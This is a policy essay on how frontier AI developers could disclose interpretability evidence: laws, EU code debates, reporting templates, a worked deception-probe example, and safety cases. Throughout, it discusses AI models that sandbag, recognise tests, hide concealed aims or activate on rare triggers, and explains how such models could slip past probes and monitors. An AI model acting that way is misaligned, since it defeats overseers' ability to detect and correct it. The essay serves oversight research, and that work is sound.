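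Political feasibility was also part of the appeal. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules, and described transparency as a light-touch approach. California's SB 53 followed much of the same design. According to a California State Senate press release, the law codifies commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. But neither California nor New York nor the EU has adopted Amodei's proposal for an explicit duty to disclose interpretability work, so the effects of such a duty remain untested.

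### The parallel argument about the European code

A similar argument arose in spring 2025, while the EU's Code of Practice was still in draft. Katalina Hernandez had posted *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* on the forum LessWrong. She wanted experts to tell the EU about the need for interpretability audits, and noted in the comments that, as far as she had seen, the third draft of the Code's safety chapter did not mention interpretability.

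The reply came from a LessWrong commenter called Ariel_ (*All of Ariel_'s Comments + Replies*). The biographical details he gives there match those of Ariel Gil, an engineer who co-founded the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that supports work on EU standards. Gil describes the Lab as a key contributor to the final Code. He was an informed participant, but he was not one of the Code's chairs and did not speak for the European Commission. He also co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares the third draft with what leading companies were already doing.

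He replied that the Code was supposed to be outcome-based, meaning that it sets results for developers to achieve and lets them choose how. He said it discussed evaluations mainly because the AI Act does, and that it could not prescribe interpretability. He added that it probably shouldn't, because the techniques were not yet good enough for a code to require them. The legal objection will hold for as long as the Act and the Code keep their present design, but the technical one could stop applying as the methods improve.

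Hernandez answered by quoting Amodei's essay. She accepted that even a duty to disclose interpretability techniques would not yet be very useful in an outcome-based code, but hoped that this would change. She conceded more than Ariel_ had argued. He had objected to making the techniques compulsory, and a company can disclose which techniques it uses without being required to use any.

The final text partly fits his description. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety chapter, signatories recognise that alternative methods deserve credit if a developer can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But the chapter names methods in some areas. For protecting unreleased weights, it lists specific measures, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a developer that departs from the list must meet the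 same objective another way. The drafters could name a standard for encryption because the technology is mature, but they had nothing comparable for interpretability. This suggests that immaturity explains interpretability's absence at least as well as any principle about outcomes does.

The Code also sets reporting requirements in places where it leaves the method open. Developers may choose their own evaluations, but they must send the AI Office random samples from each relevant one. That requirement does not go out of date when the evaluations change. The argument that methods are immature is therefore much stronger against requiring a particular test than against requiring information about the tests a developer chose to run.

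### What a vague or selective report could omit

Anthropic's system cards show why the freedom to change methods is valuable. By 2026, Anthropic had suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in at least four models, so a legislator could have asked for that specific experiment. A year earlier, Amodei had thought nobody could name one to ask for. But a statute based on the Opus 4.5 version would have been out of date by Opus 4.6, when the researchers redesigned the experiment. Regular revision would only partly solve this. The chairs of the EU Code, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, recommended scheduled reviews, for example every two years, and Anthropic's methods change faster than that.

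The drawback is that a developer could write very little. Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "We use interpretability methods where appropriate to inform our assessments before deployment." On a lenient reading, the company has disclosed how it uses interpretability. But it could hardly break this commitment, because it decides what is appropriate. A ban on false statements about compliance would then rarely apply, and a whistleblower would have little to report.

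Penalties could even encourage vagueness if the law punishes broken commitments without requiring precise ones. A company that promises to look for unspoken evaluation awareness at three points during training breaks its promise if it skips one of them, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise only to do whatever is appropriate.

Selective reporting would be harder to spot. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, only one of the four directions had much effect on misaligned behaviour. If the card had left that direction out, readers would have concluded that recognising a test hardly affected the model's behaviour, even if every sentence in the card was true. Anthropic reported all four, but another developer might not. The ban in Anthropic's proposal would not clearly apply to such an omission, because it covers statements about compliance with the framework and the missing result concerns the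 model. Whether it applied would depend largely on how broadly a court read "materially misleading".

Critics of the EU's approach had similar worries. Hernandez feared that vague obligations would turn into "performative" compliance practices. *Scaling AI Regulation*, another LessWrong post, argues that the EU told companies to prove compliance without giving them meaningful technical benchmarks, and so asked for little beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI already did.

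Vague and selective reports would also weaken the race to the top. Customers, journalists and regulators can reward a careful developer only if they can distinguish its report from a careless developer's. If companies choose what to include, one that publishes its failed experiments may well look worse than one that leaves them out.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of this approach present it as a starting point. Amodei rejected mandatory scans "at least at this stage", and Anthropic described its July proposal as an interim step while industry, governments and academics spend months or years agreeing on standards. It argued that disclosures would help policymakers decide whether they needed to regulate further. A law would also stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish voluntarily.

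A law can do some good by making existing practice hard to abandon, which is a good answer to the complaint that such laws merely copy that practice. But Anthropic's text would give interpretability reports little of this protection. A company could keep publishing system cards and drop the pages on model internals, unless its own framework committed it to interpretability work.

Defenders could also cite the danger in Amodei's footnote that a developer may train its model to pass whichever scan the law names. This is a good reason not to write a passing score into law. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to list the analyses that failed, since such a list sets no score to aim at.

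By September 2025, Anthropic had moved some way towards its critics. Its July proposal had asked developers only for a summary, but when it endorsed SB 53, it said they should have to provide "greater detail about the tests, evaluations, and mitigations they undertake". KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei also thought the bill could go further. He still objected to prescribed tests, though, saying that the previous year's bill was based on a good idea but that its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

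Anthropic had thus come to want developers to report more, but it still opposed rules about which tests they run. However, a law that asks for more detail has to specify which details, and so begins to prescribe a format. Anthropic's statements are about a year old and don't show what it would support today. The LessWrong exchange is older, and took place before Anthropic published any of the system-card findings described above.

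## The case for a common reporting template

Under a common template, every developer would report which model it examined, what method it used, how often that method is wrong, and what failed. Developers would still choose their own methods. A developer that had done no internal analysis could answer "none", but would have to do so publicly.

### Why the questions should be the same

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), makes an early version of the argument. It compares what several developers had published about their models. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the sources of LLaMA's training data, but for LLaMA 2 it said little more than that the data came from a new mix of public sources. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. The BigScience research project, by contrast,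 documented the data behind its BLOOMZ model in detail. NTIA objected that readers could not compare such models or "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", meaning that they could not tell whether a developer was withholding information or did not have it.

The agency was discussing AI documentation in general, but the problem is worse for model internals because outsiders have little other information about them. If a form has a box for unspoken evaluation awareness, for example, the developer must either report what it found or admit that it never looked. A false entry is also much easier to punish than an omission.

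Standard questions can also reveal choices that look like technical details. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, reasoning that a model that declines may well be able to do the task. She finds this defensible, but it is a decision about which error to risk, and the card does not identify it as one. She wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements. Developers would have to explain their choices, but the Office would not prescribe them.

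Reports on model internals involve many choices that affect the reported figures. For example, Anthropic used an any-of-50 rule to measure awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6. A stricter rule would have produced a lower figure from the same data.

### What earlier templates require, and who uses them

Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting AI evaluations. None of those described here is mainly about interpretability, but they show which questions are useful to include and how willing developers are to answer them.

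The most detailed template is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting how models perform on fixed sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat the test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model it tested and how it drew out the model's best performance. It also gives the scores with their uncertainty, a human or other baseline, and the result that would have changed its conclusion. Each criterion has a minimum version and a full-credit version. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer shows it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement instead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough account of a poor test could score well.

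*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate it. Together the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, so most of the standard is within reach of companies that already publish a lot. However, a single report usually met far fewer for any one test, at most 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. No report gave an example question, fully explained how the testers elicited the model's answers, or specified a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

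One example in STREAM shows how much a small detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader of its report could not have known that the format masked a clear improvement. It is not clear that any developer has adopted STREAM.

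*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the result. It also proposes that evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The researchers scored 20 published reports from 0 to 2 on each of these items. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on selection and payment. No report gave a comprehensive account of access. Access matters a great deal for interpretability because an evaluator without white-box access can't check a finding about activations. Reporting also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents having average scores from 0.56 to 1.44.

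Two other projects have confusingly similar names. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary in which a developer lists each capability it tested, the benchmark, the scoring metric and the prompting method, along with safety results and any third-party risk assessment. The researchers filled in three cards themselves from public documents. The card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 has 13 benchmark scores but no metric or prompting method for any of them, and no safety results. The researchers say they have not yet established whether the format is useful.

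The other project, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), uses software to build cards from published results, so developers do not have to fill in a form. It so far covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. The EvalEval Coalition runs a public site for the cards, where readers can flag errors. The collection shows that current reporting is poor. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Of the pairings of model and benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

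Evaluation Cards are in use, but Ghosh and colleagues report that most such templates remain proposals and that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. This is a serious problem for an interpretability template. Software can compile benchmark scores because developers publish them and outsiders can often run the benchmarks themselves. But if a developer keeps its weights private, only the developer and those it gives access can examine the activations, and there may be no published results to collect. An interpretability template would therefore probably need to be legally required or strongly encouraged by customers and regulators.

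The closest precedent in subject matter is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposed that frontier developers use standard tests of how well a monitor can follow the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards, and use the scores in training and release decisions. They could stop if the tests demonstrably had no safety value for their purposes.

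A Google DeepMind team soon offered a way to produce such scores. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer).

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends five indicators for system cards, each of which at least one leading developer had already disclosed. Four are naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift, and the fifth combines third-party access to the reasoning with relevant facts about the model's architecture. Some companies therefore already follow parts of the 2025 proposal, although not yet in a common form. The disclosed figures come largely from developers' own evaluations,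 and the 2026 proposal also recommends repeating an audit across developers with deeper access. This precedent is the most encouraging because it suggests that developers may disclose this kind of information before any law requires it. However, written reasoning is model output, so a template for model internals needs further questions.

### What to ask about a finding inside a model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It is falsifiable if a test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in cases they have not yet tried.

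Lee and colleagues use machine translation to illustrate the difficulty. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron (a single unit of the network) that drives this choice. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might be responding to doctors, which would mean the model is assigning gender by profession. It might also be responding to men, in which case the model could simply be expressing a gender that the sentence has made clear. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. To choose between them, the researchers need to predict how the neuron will respond to sentences about women doctors, or about men who are not doctors, and then test those predictions.

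They also rate four families of methods against the three standards and find that none clearly meets all of them. Probes are rated reproducible but get a "maybe" on the other two standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and also get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are brief judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a template should require evidence on each standard, not just the name of a method.

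Barez and colleagues turn similar concerns into things that researchers can measure. They complain that interpretability papers often report carefully selected examples, leave out negative results and omit comparisons with simple alternatives. Papers also tend to favour explanations that people find persuasive over those that match the model. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions. The invented question about the river in the capital of France can illustrate these dimensions. In that example, researchers suspect that a "Paris" feature leads the model to answer "the Seine".

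*Attribution faithfulness* applies to methods that score each part of a model by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers check the scores by removing parts one at a time and measuring how much the answer changes. If an attribution graph gives "Paris" a high score but the model still answers "the Seine" just as confidently when "Paris" is removed, the score is wrong. The main metric is the correlation between the scores and the measured effects over many prompts.

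*Completeness* is the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for. If removing "Paris" makes a meaningful difference on 70 of 100 similar questions, completeness is 70%. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead report how much of the variation in the activations it fails to reproduce, or a related measure called loss recovery.

A finding has *stability* if it persists under changes that should not affect it. Researchers can test this by retraining the tool from a different random starting point, altering its settings slightly, or rephrasing the prompts. If a "Paris" feature appears in only one of five retrained dictionaries, it may reflect that dictionary more than the model.

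*Human interpretability* is about whether an explanation helps people. In one test, people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy. If they predict 70% of answers correctly with the explanation and 55% without it, the score is 15 percentage points.

The remaining dimension, *causal validity*, is the most important for safety claims because it distinguishes information that a model uses from information that is only present in it. It has three main measures. Let S be the component under study (a feature, a direction or a whole circuit), B the behaviour of interest, and M the model's average score for B on a set of relevant prompts. To remove or "ablate" S, researchers replace its activations with neutral reference values and let the rest of the model run as usual.

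Necessity is the fraction of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove S:

Necessity = 1 − M(S removed) / M(intact)

A value of 0 means that removing S made no difference on average, and a value of 1 means that the behaviour vanished.

Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when researchers keep S and replace everything outside it:

Sufficiency = M(only S kept) / M(intact)

Specificity compares the effect on B with the effects on other behaviours. If Δ(B) is the drop in the score for B when researchers remove S, then:

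Specificity = |Δ(B)| / (|Δ(B)| + |Δ(C₁)| + |Δ(C₂)| + …)

where C₁, C₂ and so on are control behaviours that S ought not to affect. A component that matters only for deception would score close to 1. One that the model needs for producing any coherent sentence would score low, even if removing it stopped the model from deceiving anyone.

Each of these numbers needs context. Almost any damage to a model can weaken a behaviour, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to repeat the necessity and sufficiency tests on random components of the same size. Specificity depends on which controls the researchers choose. With no controls, it equals 1 for any component that has an effect, and adding a control can never raise it. A developer that reports a specificity of 0.9 without listing the controls therefore tells readers little. Readers also shouldn't expect high values on every measure, because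 a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Barez and colleagues call their framework a starting point for standardisation. They say that their formulas are not the only correct ones, and that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. Testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources and could be impractical for large studies. Human studies are particularly slow and subjective. Results can also depend on the task, since a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

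These caveats limit what a template can reasonably require. If nobody can justify a pass mark, the form should ask for the number and set no minimum. If full testing is too expensive, the form should accept "not tested" with a reason. It can also require fewer tests for some methods than for others. For probes, Barez and colleagues prioritise necessity, specificity, interventions on the direction the probe reads, and whether the probe still works when trained on a different sample. They do not list sufficiency as a priority, which makes sense because few people would expect one direction in activation space to produce deception with the rest of the network switched off.

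### A template with twelve fields

None of these proposals includes a form for developers to report findings about a model's internals in a system card. The template below combines the proposals for illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. It divides the answers among the safety framework, the system card and a confidential annex for a regulator or another trusted third party.

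| Field | Safety framework | System card | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Kinds of claim that internal analysis may support | The claim, and what result would have refuted it | – |
| Model version | Stages of training at which analysis takes place | Version examined, and how it differs from the released one | Internal version names |
| Method | Methods the developer expects to use | Method used, and how often staff consulted it during training | Exact settings; the probe or dictionary itself |
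| Data | – | Source, size and labelling of training and test data | Random samples |
| Error rates | – | Misses and false alarms, as counts | Results by type of case |
| Baselines | Comparisons the developer will always make | Results for random components and simpler methods | – |
| Causal test | When a claim needs one | Necessity, specificity and the controls, or "not tested" | Full results |
| Stability | – | Results across retrained tools and different data | Full results |
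| Unexplained share | – | How much of the behaviour the finding leaves unexplained | – |
| Negative results | Promise to list every analysis | Analyses that failed or found nothing | Details of each |
| Effect on release decision | Results that would delay or change a release | What the developer did because of the result | Internal decision record |
| Who checked it | Policy on outside checks | Names, access, payment and disagreements | Checkers' full report |

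The framework contains the commitments a developer can make before it has any results. If a company states in advance which finding would delay a release, it cannot quietly change that criterion afterwards, and California could enforce the commitment. Numbers do not belong in the framework because they change with every model.

The annex is for material that would lose its value or cause harm if it became public. Someone with the exact probe could search for deceptive text that it misses. Test transcripts could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. STREAM's approach to hazardous details would work here, with a third party confirming in the system card that it has seen the annex. In the EU, the annex could form part of the Model Report.

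Companies might still be tempted to move everything awkward into the annex, though they would have little excuse to do so for most of the fields. A developer can say that its probe misses one case in ten, or that three of its five analyses found nothing, without revealing how to build the probe. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold the method's exact settings, but a much less plausible reason to withhold the error rates.

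Two fields go beyond what most of the precedents require. The field for error rates is largely new, because the precedents mainly cover tests of what a model can do and contain little about how often a detector is wrong. The field for how often staff consulted the method during training is also largely new, and follows from Amodei's warning about training a model to pass internal tests.

Even if every developer completed the same form, their numbers might not be comparable, since each would choose its own data and baselines. The form would at least show readers those choices.

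### The template filled in for an invented probe

Suppose that a developer builds a probe to detect deception. It collects 1,000 transcripts of its model at work, and people read all of them and label 20 as deceptive. The probe flags 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones:

- correct flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- false alarms: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- total flags: 18 + 49 = 67
- share of flags that are correct: 18 / 67 ≈ 27%

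Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though both error rates seem low, because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1 and a small percentage of them is still a large number. If the developer had tested the same probe on 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts, it would have had 450 correct flags and 25 false alarms, and could have reported that 95% of flags were correct. Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide. The probe classifies 949 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, but a probe that never flagged anything would get 980 right. Because these percentages depend on the mix of transcripts, the template asks for counts.

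The detection rate is also uncertain, because detecting 18 of only 20 deceptive transcripts is consistent with a true rate of about 70% to 97%.

Next, the developer tests whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. It takes a set of prompts that tempt the model to deceive, and graders score the responses for deception from 0 to 1. The intact model averages 0.80. With the direction ablated, it averages 0.20, and with a random direction ablated instead, it averages 0.76:

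- necessity of the probe's direction: 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.75
- necessity of the random direction: 1 − 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.05

The gap between 0.75 and 0.05 is good evidence that this direction contributes to deception and that the drop doesn't come only from disturbing the model. It doesn't show that the direction represents deception in particular. Suppose the same ablation also lowers the model's fiction-writing score by 0.30 and its factual accuracy score by 0.10. Specificity is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.60. The direction may represent something broader, such as saying things that are not literally true, which is common to fiction and deception. Finding that many of the 49 false alarms were stories would support this reading.

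The completed system-card entry might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The probe detects most cases in which the model deceives a user. Detection below 80%, or an equal effect from a random direction, would have refuted this. |
| Model version | A version from two weeks before release, with safeguards off. Not repeated on the released model. |
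| Method | Linear probe at one middle layer. Staff consulted it four times during training and never trained the model on its output. |
| Data | Trained on 4,000 role-played transcripts. Tested on 1,000 from internal use, 20 of them deceptive according to human readers. |
| Error rates | Missed 2 of 20 deceptive transcripts. Flagged 49 of 980 honest ones. 18 of 67 flags correct (27%). |
| Baselines | A language model that read only the text caught 15 of 20, with 20 false alarms. The probe caught 4 of the 5 it missed. |
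| Causal test | Necessity 0.75, against 0.05 for a random direction. Specificity 0.60, with fiction and factual accuracy as controls. Sufficiency not tested. |
| Stability | Five retrained probes caught between 16 and 18 of the 20. |
| Unexplained share | A quarter of the deception score remained after ablation. Cause unknown. |
| Negative results | On a separate set of 40 transcripts in which the model misled users by leaving out facts, the probe caught 14. Probes at two other layers failed. |
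| Effect on release decision | None on the release itself. Staff read all 67 flagged transcripts. |
| Who checked it | The developer's own staff only. |

Without the template, the developer might have written, "Our probe detects 90% of deceptive behaviour, and ablation confirmed that the model relies on the direction it reads." That sentence leaves out the 49 false alarms and the fact that the probe misses about two-thirds of deceptions by omission, yet a court would probably not find it misleading. The template puts the safety claim and the negative results in the same table, so a reader can see that the claim is too broad. The probe detects most false statements, but the evidence does not show that it detects most deception.

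The completed form also shows that the probe is useful for choosing which transcripts to read. Staff who read only the 67 flagged transcripts would find 18 of the 20 deceptive ones without reading the other 933. The baseline shows that the probe is worth using alongside a monitor that reads the text, because together they would catch 19 of the 20. The probe is a much weaker basis for declaring the model honest, and the entry on the release decision suggests that the developer knew this.

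Some errors would not appear on the form even if a developer answered every question truthfully, because the developer would not know about them. All the figures for detection and false alarms depend on how people labelled the transcripts. If the model deceived the labellers, its best deceptions are among the 980 transcripts they labelled honest. Some of the 49 false alarms could then be correct detections, and the true number of missed deceptions could be well above two.

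## The case for making demonstrated understanding a condition of release

A developer could truthfully complete a common template, report that its probe misses most deception by omission, and release the model the same day. Some researchers therefore think reporting is not enough. They want a developer to show that it understands a model before releasing it, and perhaps before training it further.

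### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger set out an early version of this position in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He later led the experiment described above, in which researchers trained a model to write flawed code when the prompt gave a certain year.

Hubinger had few complaints about behavioural tests of what a model can do. To test whether a model can write malware, for example, testers can fine-tune it on malware tasks. A model that holds back scores badly, so the training pushes it to reveal its ability. Training puts no such pressure on a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, because that model already scores well on tests of what it is inclined to do.

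He also thought that checking a finished model for deception might be harder than training an honest one. The checker has to catch a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, whereas a developer that prevents deception from arising may never face such a model. He feared that regulators would settle early on having outside auditors run behavioural tests without access to a model's internals or earlier checkpoints. If passing such tests were enough for a model to be considered safe, companies would have little reason to find out whether their models were deceptive.

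OpenAI has since made an admission that supports part of this. According to a September 2026 report in Transformer, a publication on AI, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model covertly sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This does not show that Astra sandbagged, although one OpenAI researcher said he was very worried that it was doing so on safety-related tasks.

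Hubinger's alternative was to evaluate the developer's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to explain what sort of model it got and why. The more capable the model proved in tests, the more understanding the developer would need. That understanding would have to be good enough to catch dangerous failures. In a follow-up comment, he added that the test should cover the worst case, because a good average over a narrow set of inputs could hide a rare disaster.

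He wanted the standard to let developers choose their method. Instead of using interpretability, a developer could give a convincing account of how its training produced the model. But in a later post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he called the evaluations he had in mind "mechanistic", so he probably expected developers to rely heavily on analysis of the model's internals.

### Why no existing test was good enough

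Hubinger admitted that it was very unclear what proving such understanding would look like, and he found problems with all the available techniques.

In *causal scrubbing*, researchers state which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and how. If their explanation is right, some activations should make no difference to the behaviour, so they replace those with activations from other inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation is sufficient. But the explanation "the whole model matters" always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a remedy that penalised larger explanations and let an adversary search for parts the researchers had wrongly called unimportant.

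Planted-problem tests, which Hubinger calls auditing games, measure how well a set of tools can tell models apart rather than how well a developer understands the model it wants to release.

A third option is to ask the developer to predict how its model will behave in new situations. The developer could pass this test without understanding the model, by training a similar one and observing its behaviour. Testers may also be unable to create the situation that matters. For example, a deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that no one has been able to factor, so no tester could supply that input.

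Hubinger later suggested another test, in which a red team finds a bad behaviour and the developer must remove it only by deleting training data, not by adding examples of good behaviour. Success would be evidence that the developer knew what the model had learned from which data. But each test would require retraining a frontier model, which Hubinger agreed was too expensive to do literally.

### Internal evidence in a safety case

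A developer could also present its understanding as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

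A developer might want to argue that its model has no concealed aim of weakening human control over itself or its successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, divides a similar question into four parts. The table uses those parts, but the evidence in its other two columns is illustrative and does not come from Apollo's plan.

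| Part of the claim | Behaviour and records | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, grading rules, sampled transcripts | Whether related features grew stronger between checkpoints |
| Tests do not elicit subversion | Red-teaming | The same tests with the internal signs of a test suppressed |
| The model has not attempted it in internal use | Logs of its actions | A scan for attempts that the model's text does not mention |
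| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | How often a monitor catches it in written reasoning | A detector for reasoning that the model does not write down |

The internal evidence is most valuable in the last row, because a concealed aim may never appear in the model's text. Finding nothing when running a detector on the model's activations supports the claim only if the detector would have found such an aim had it been there. The developer can test this by planting a concealed aim in copies of the model and counting how many the detector catches.

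Testing a detector on a small number of planted copies gives only weak evidence that it is reliable. A detector that catches only 86% of planted copies would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. To establish a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the developer would need to test about 300 planted copies without a single miss.

How much a clean scan should reassure anyone also depends on how likely the aim was beforehand. Let *p* be that probability, *d* the chance that the detector finds the aim if it exists, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean scan:

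P(aim | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With *p* at 10%, *d* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a clean scan lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.2%. But the 90% comes from planted aims, and aims that arise in ordinary training may look quite different inside the model. If the detector finds only 30% of these, a clean scan lowers the probability only to 7.6%.

The safety case still doesn't show how well the detector works on aims that models acquire by themselves. To measure this, the developer would need models with such aims and proof that they had them, and a developer that could reliably get that proof would have little need for the detector. The detector could also miss an aim that is stored in the weights and becomes active only on a rare trigger, because the activations on ordinary inputs may contain no trace of it.

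The usual methods of safety engineering do not obviously close the gap. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers normally argue that a system is safe under stated operating conditions, and doubts it is clear how to apply their methods to highly capable AI. If a model has a concealed aim, the stated conditions are hard to rely on, because the model may behave well in exactly the conditions its developer thought to list.

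### The role of internals in OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review the case and that any one of them could veto the run.

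The guidelines give model internals no evident role. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists their headings, which include training environments, alignment measurement, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. None of the headings concerns weights or activations. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the contents in more detail and does not mention analysis of model internals either. It says the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

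Internal analysis could still contribute to at least two of the items. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block a run. A threshold based on the model's written remarks would miss unspoken recognition, which made up most of the awareness that Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview. OpenAI also wants developers to find the root causes of misaligned behaviour, and they could look for these in the model's activations.

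OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. OpenAI had also brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse model internals during training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing this and other outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. The people running the training therefore seem to receive this analysis as advice, not as a condition they must meet before continuing.

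Later that month, OpenAI's leaders made a proposal with a structure like Hubinger's. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour. Monitoring is a lower bar than understanding, because a developer might catch nearly every harmful action without being able to explain why the model attempted any of them.

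OpenAI's September proposal for international standards is explicitly not a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the November text leaves enforcement open.

### Buyers, insurers and auditors

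Private bodies, as well as governments, could demand evidence of understanding. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that private audits, certification, insurance and procurement all need causal evidence from inside models, because a model's outputs can look good even when its reasoning is unsafe. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, including tamper-proof logs that trace a decision to the circuits behind it.

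An auditor could use the evidence to check whether the circuits that detect bias respond alike to different demographic groups. A certification body could repeat a standard intervention on each new version of a model to see whether a circuit still works the same way. Insurers, when assessing risk, could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and buyers could require traceability in their contracts.

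Much of this depends on models and tools that don't yet exist. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that important methods do not scale to frontier models, that the field lacks standard benchmarks for explanations, and that one behaviour may have several valid explanations. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. They argue more convincingly that these institutions would benefit from causal evidence than that anyone can now supply it.

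*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes less than a condition of release. It recommends that US federal agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy advanced AI for high-stakes work. An agency could do this by treating how poorly a system is understood as part of its cost.

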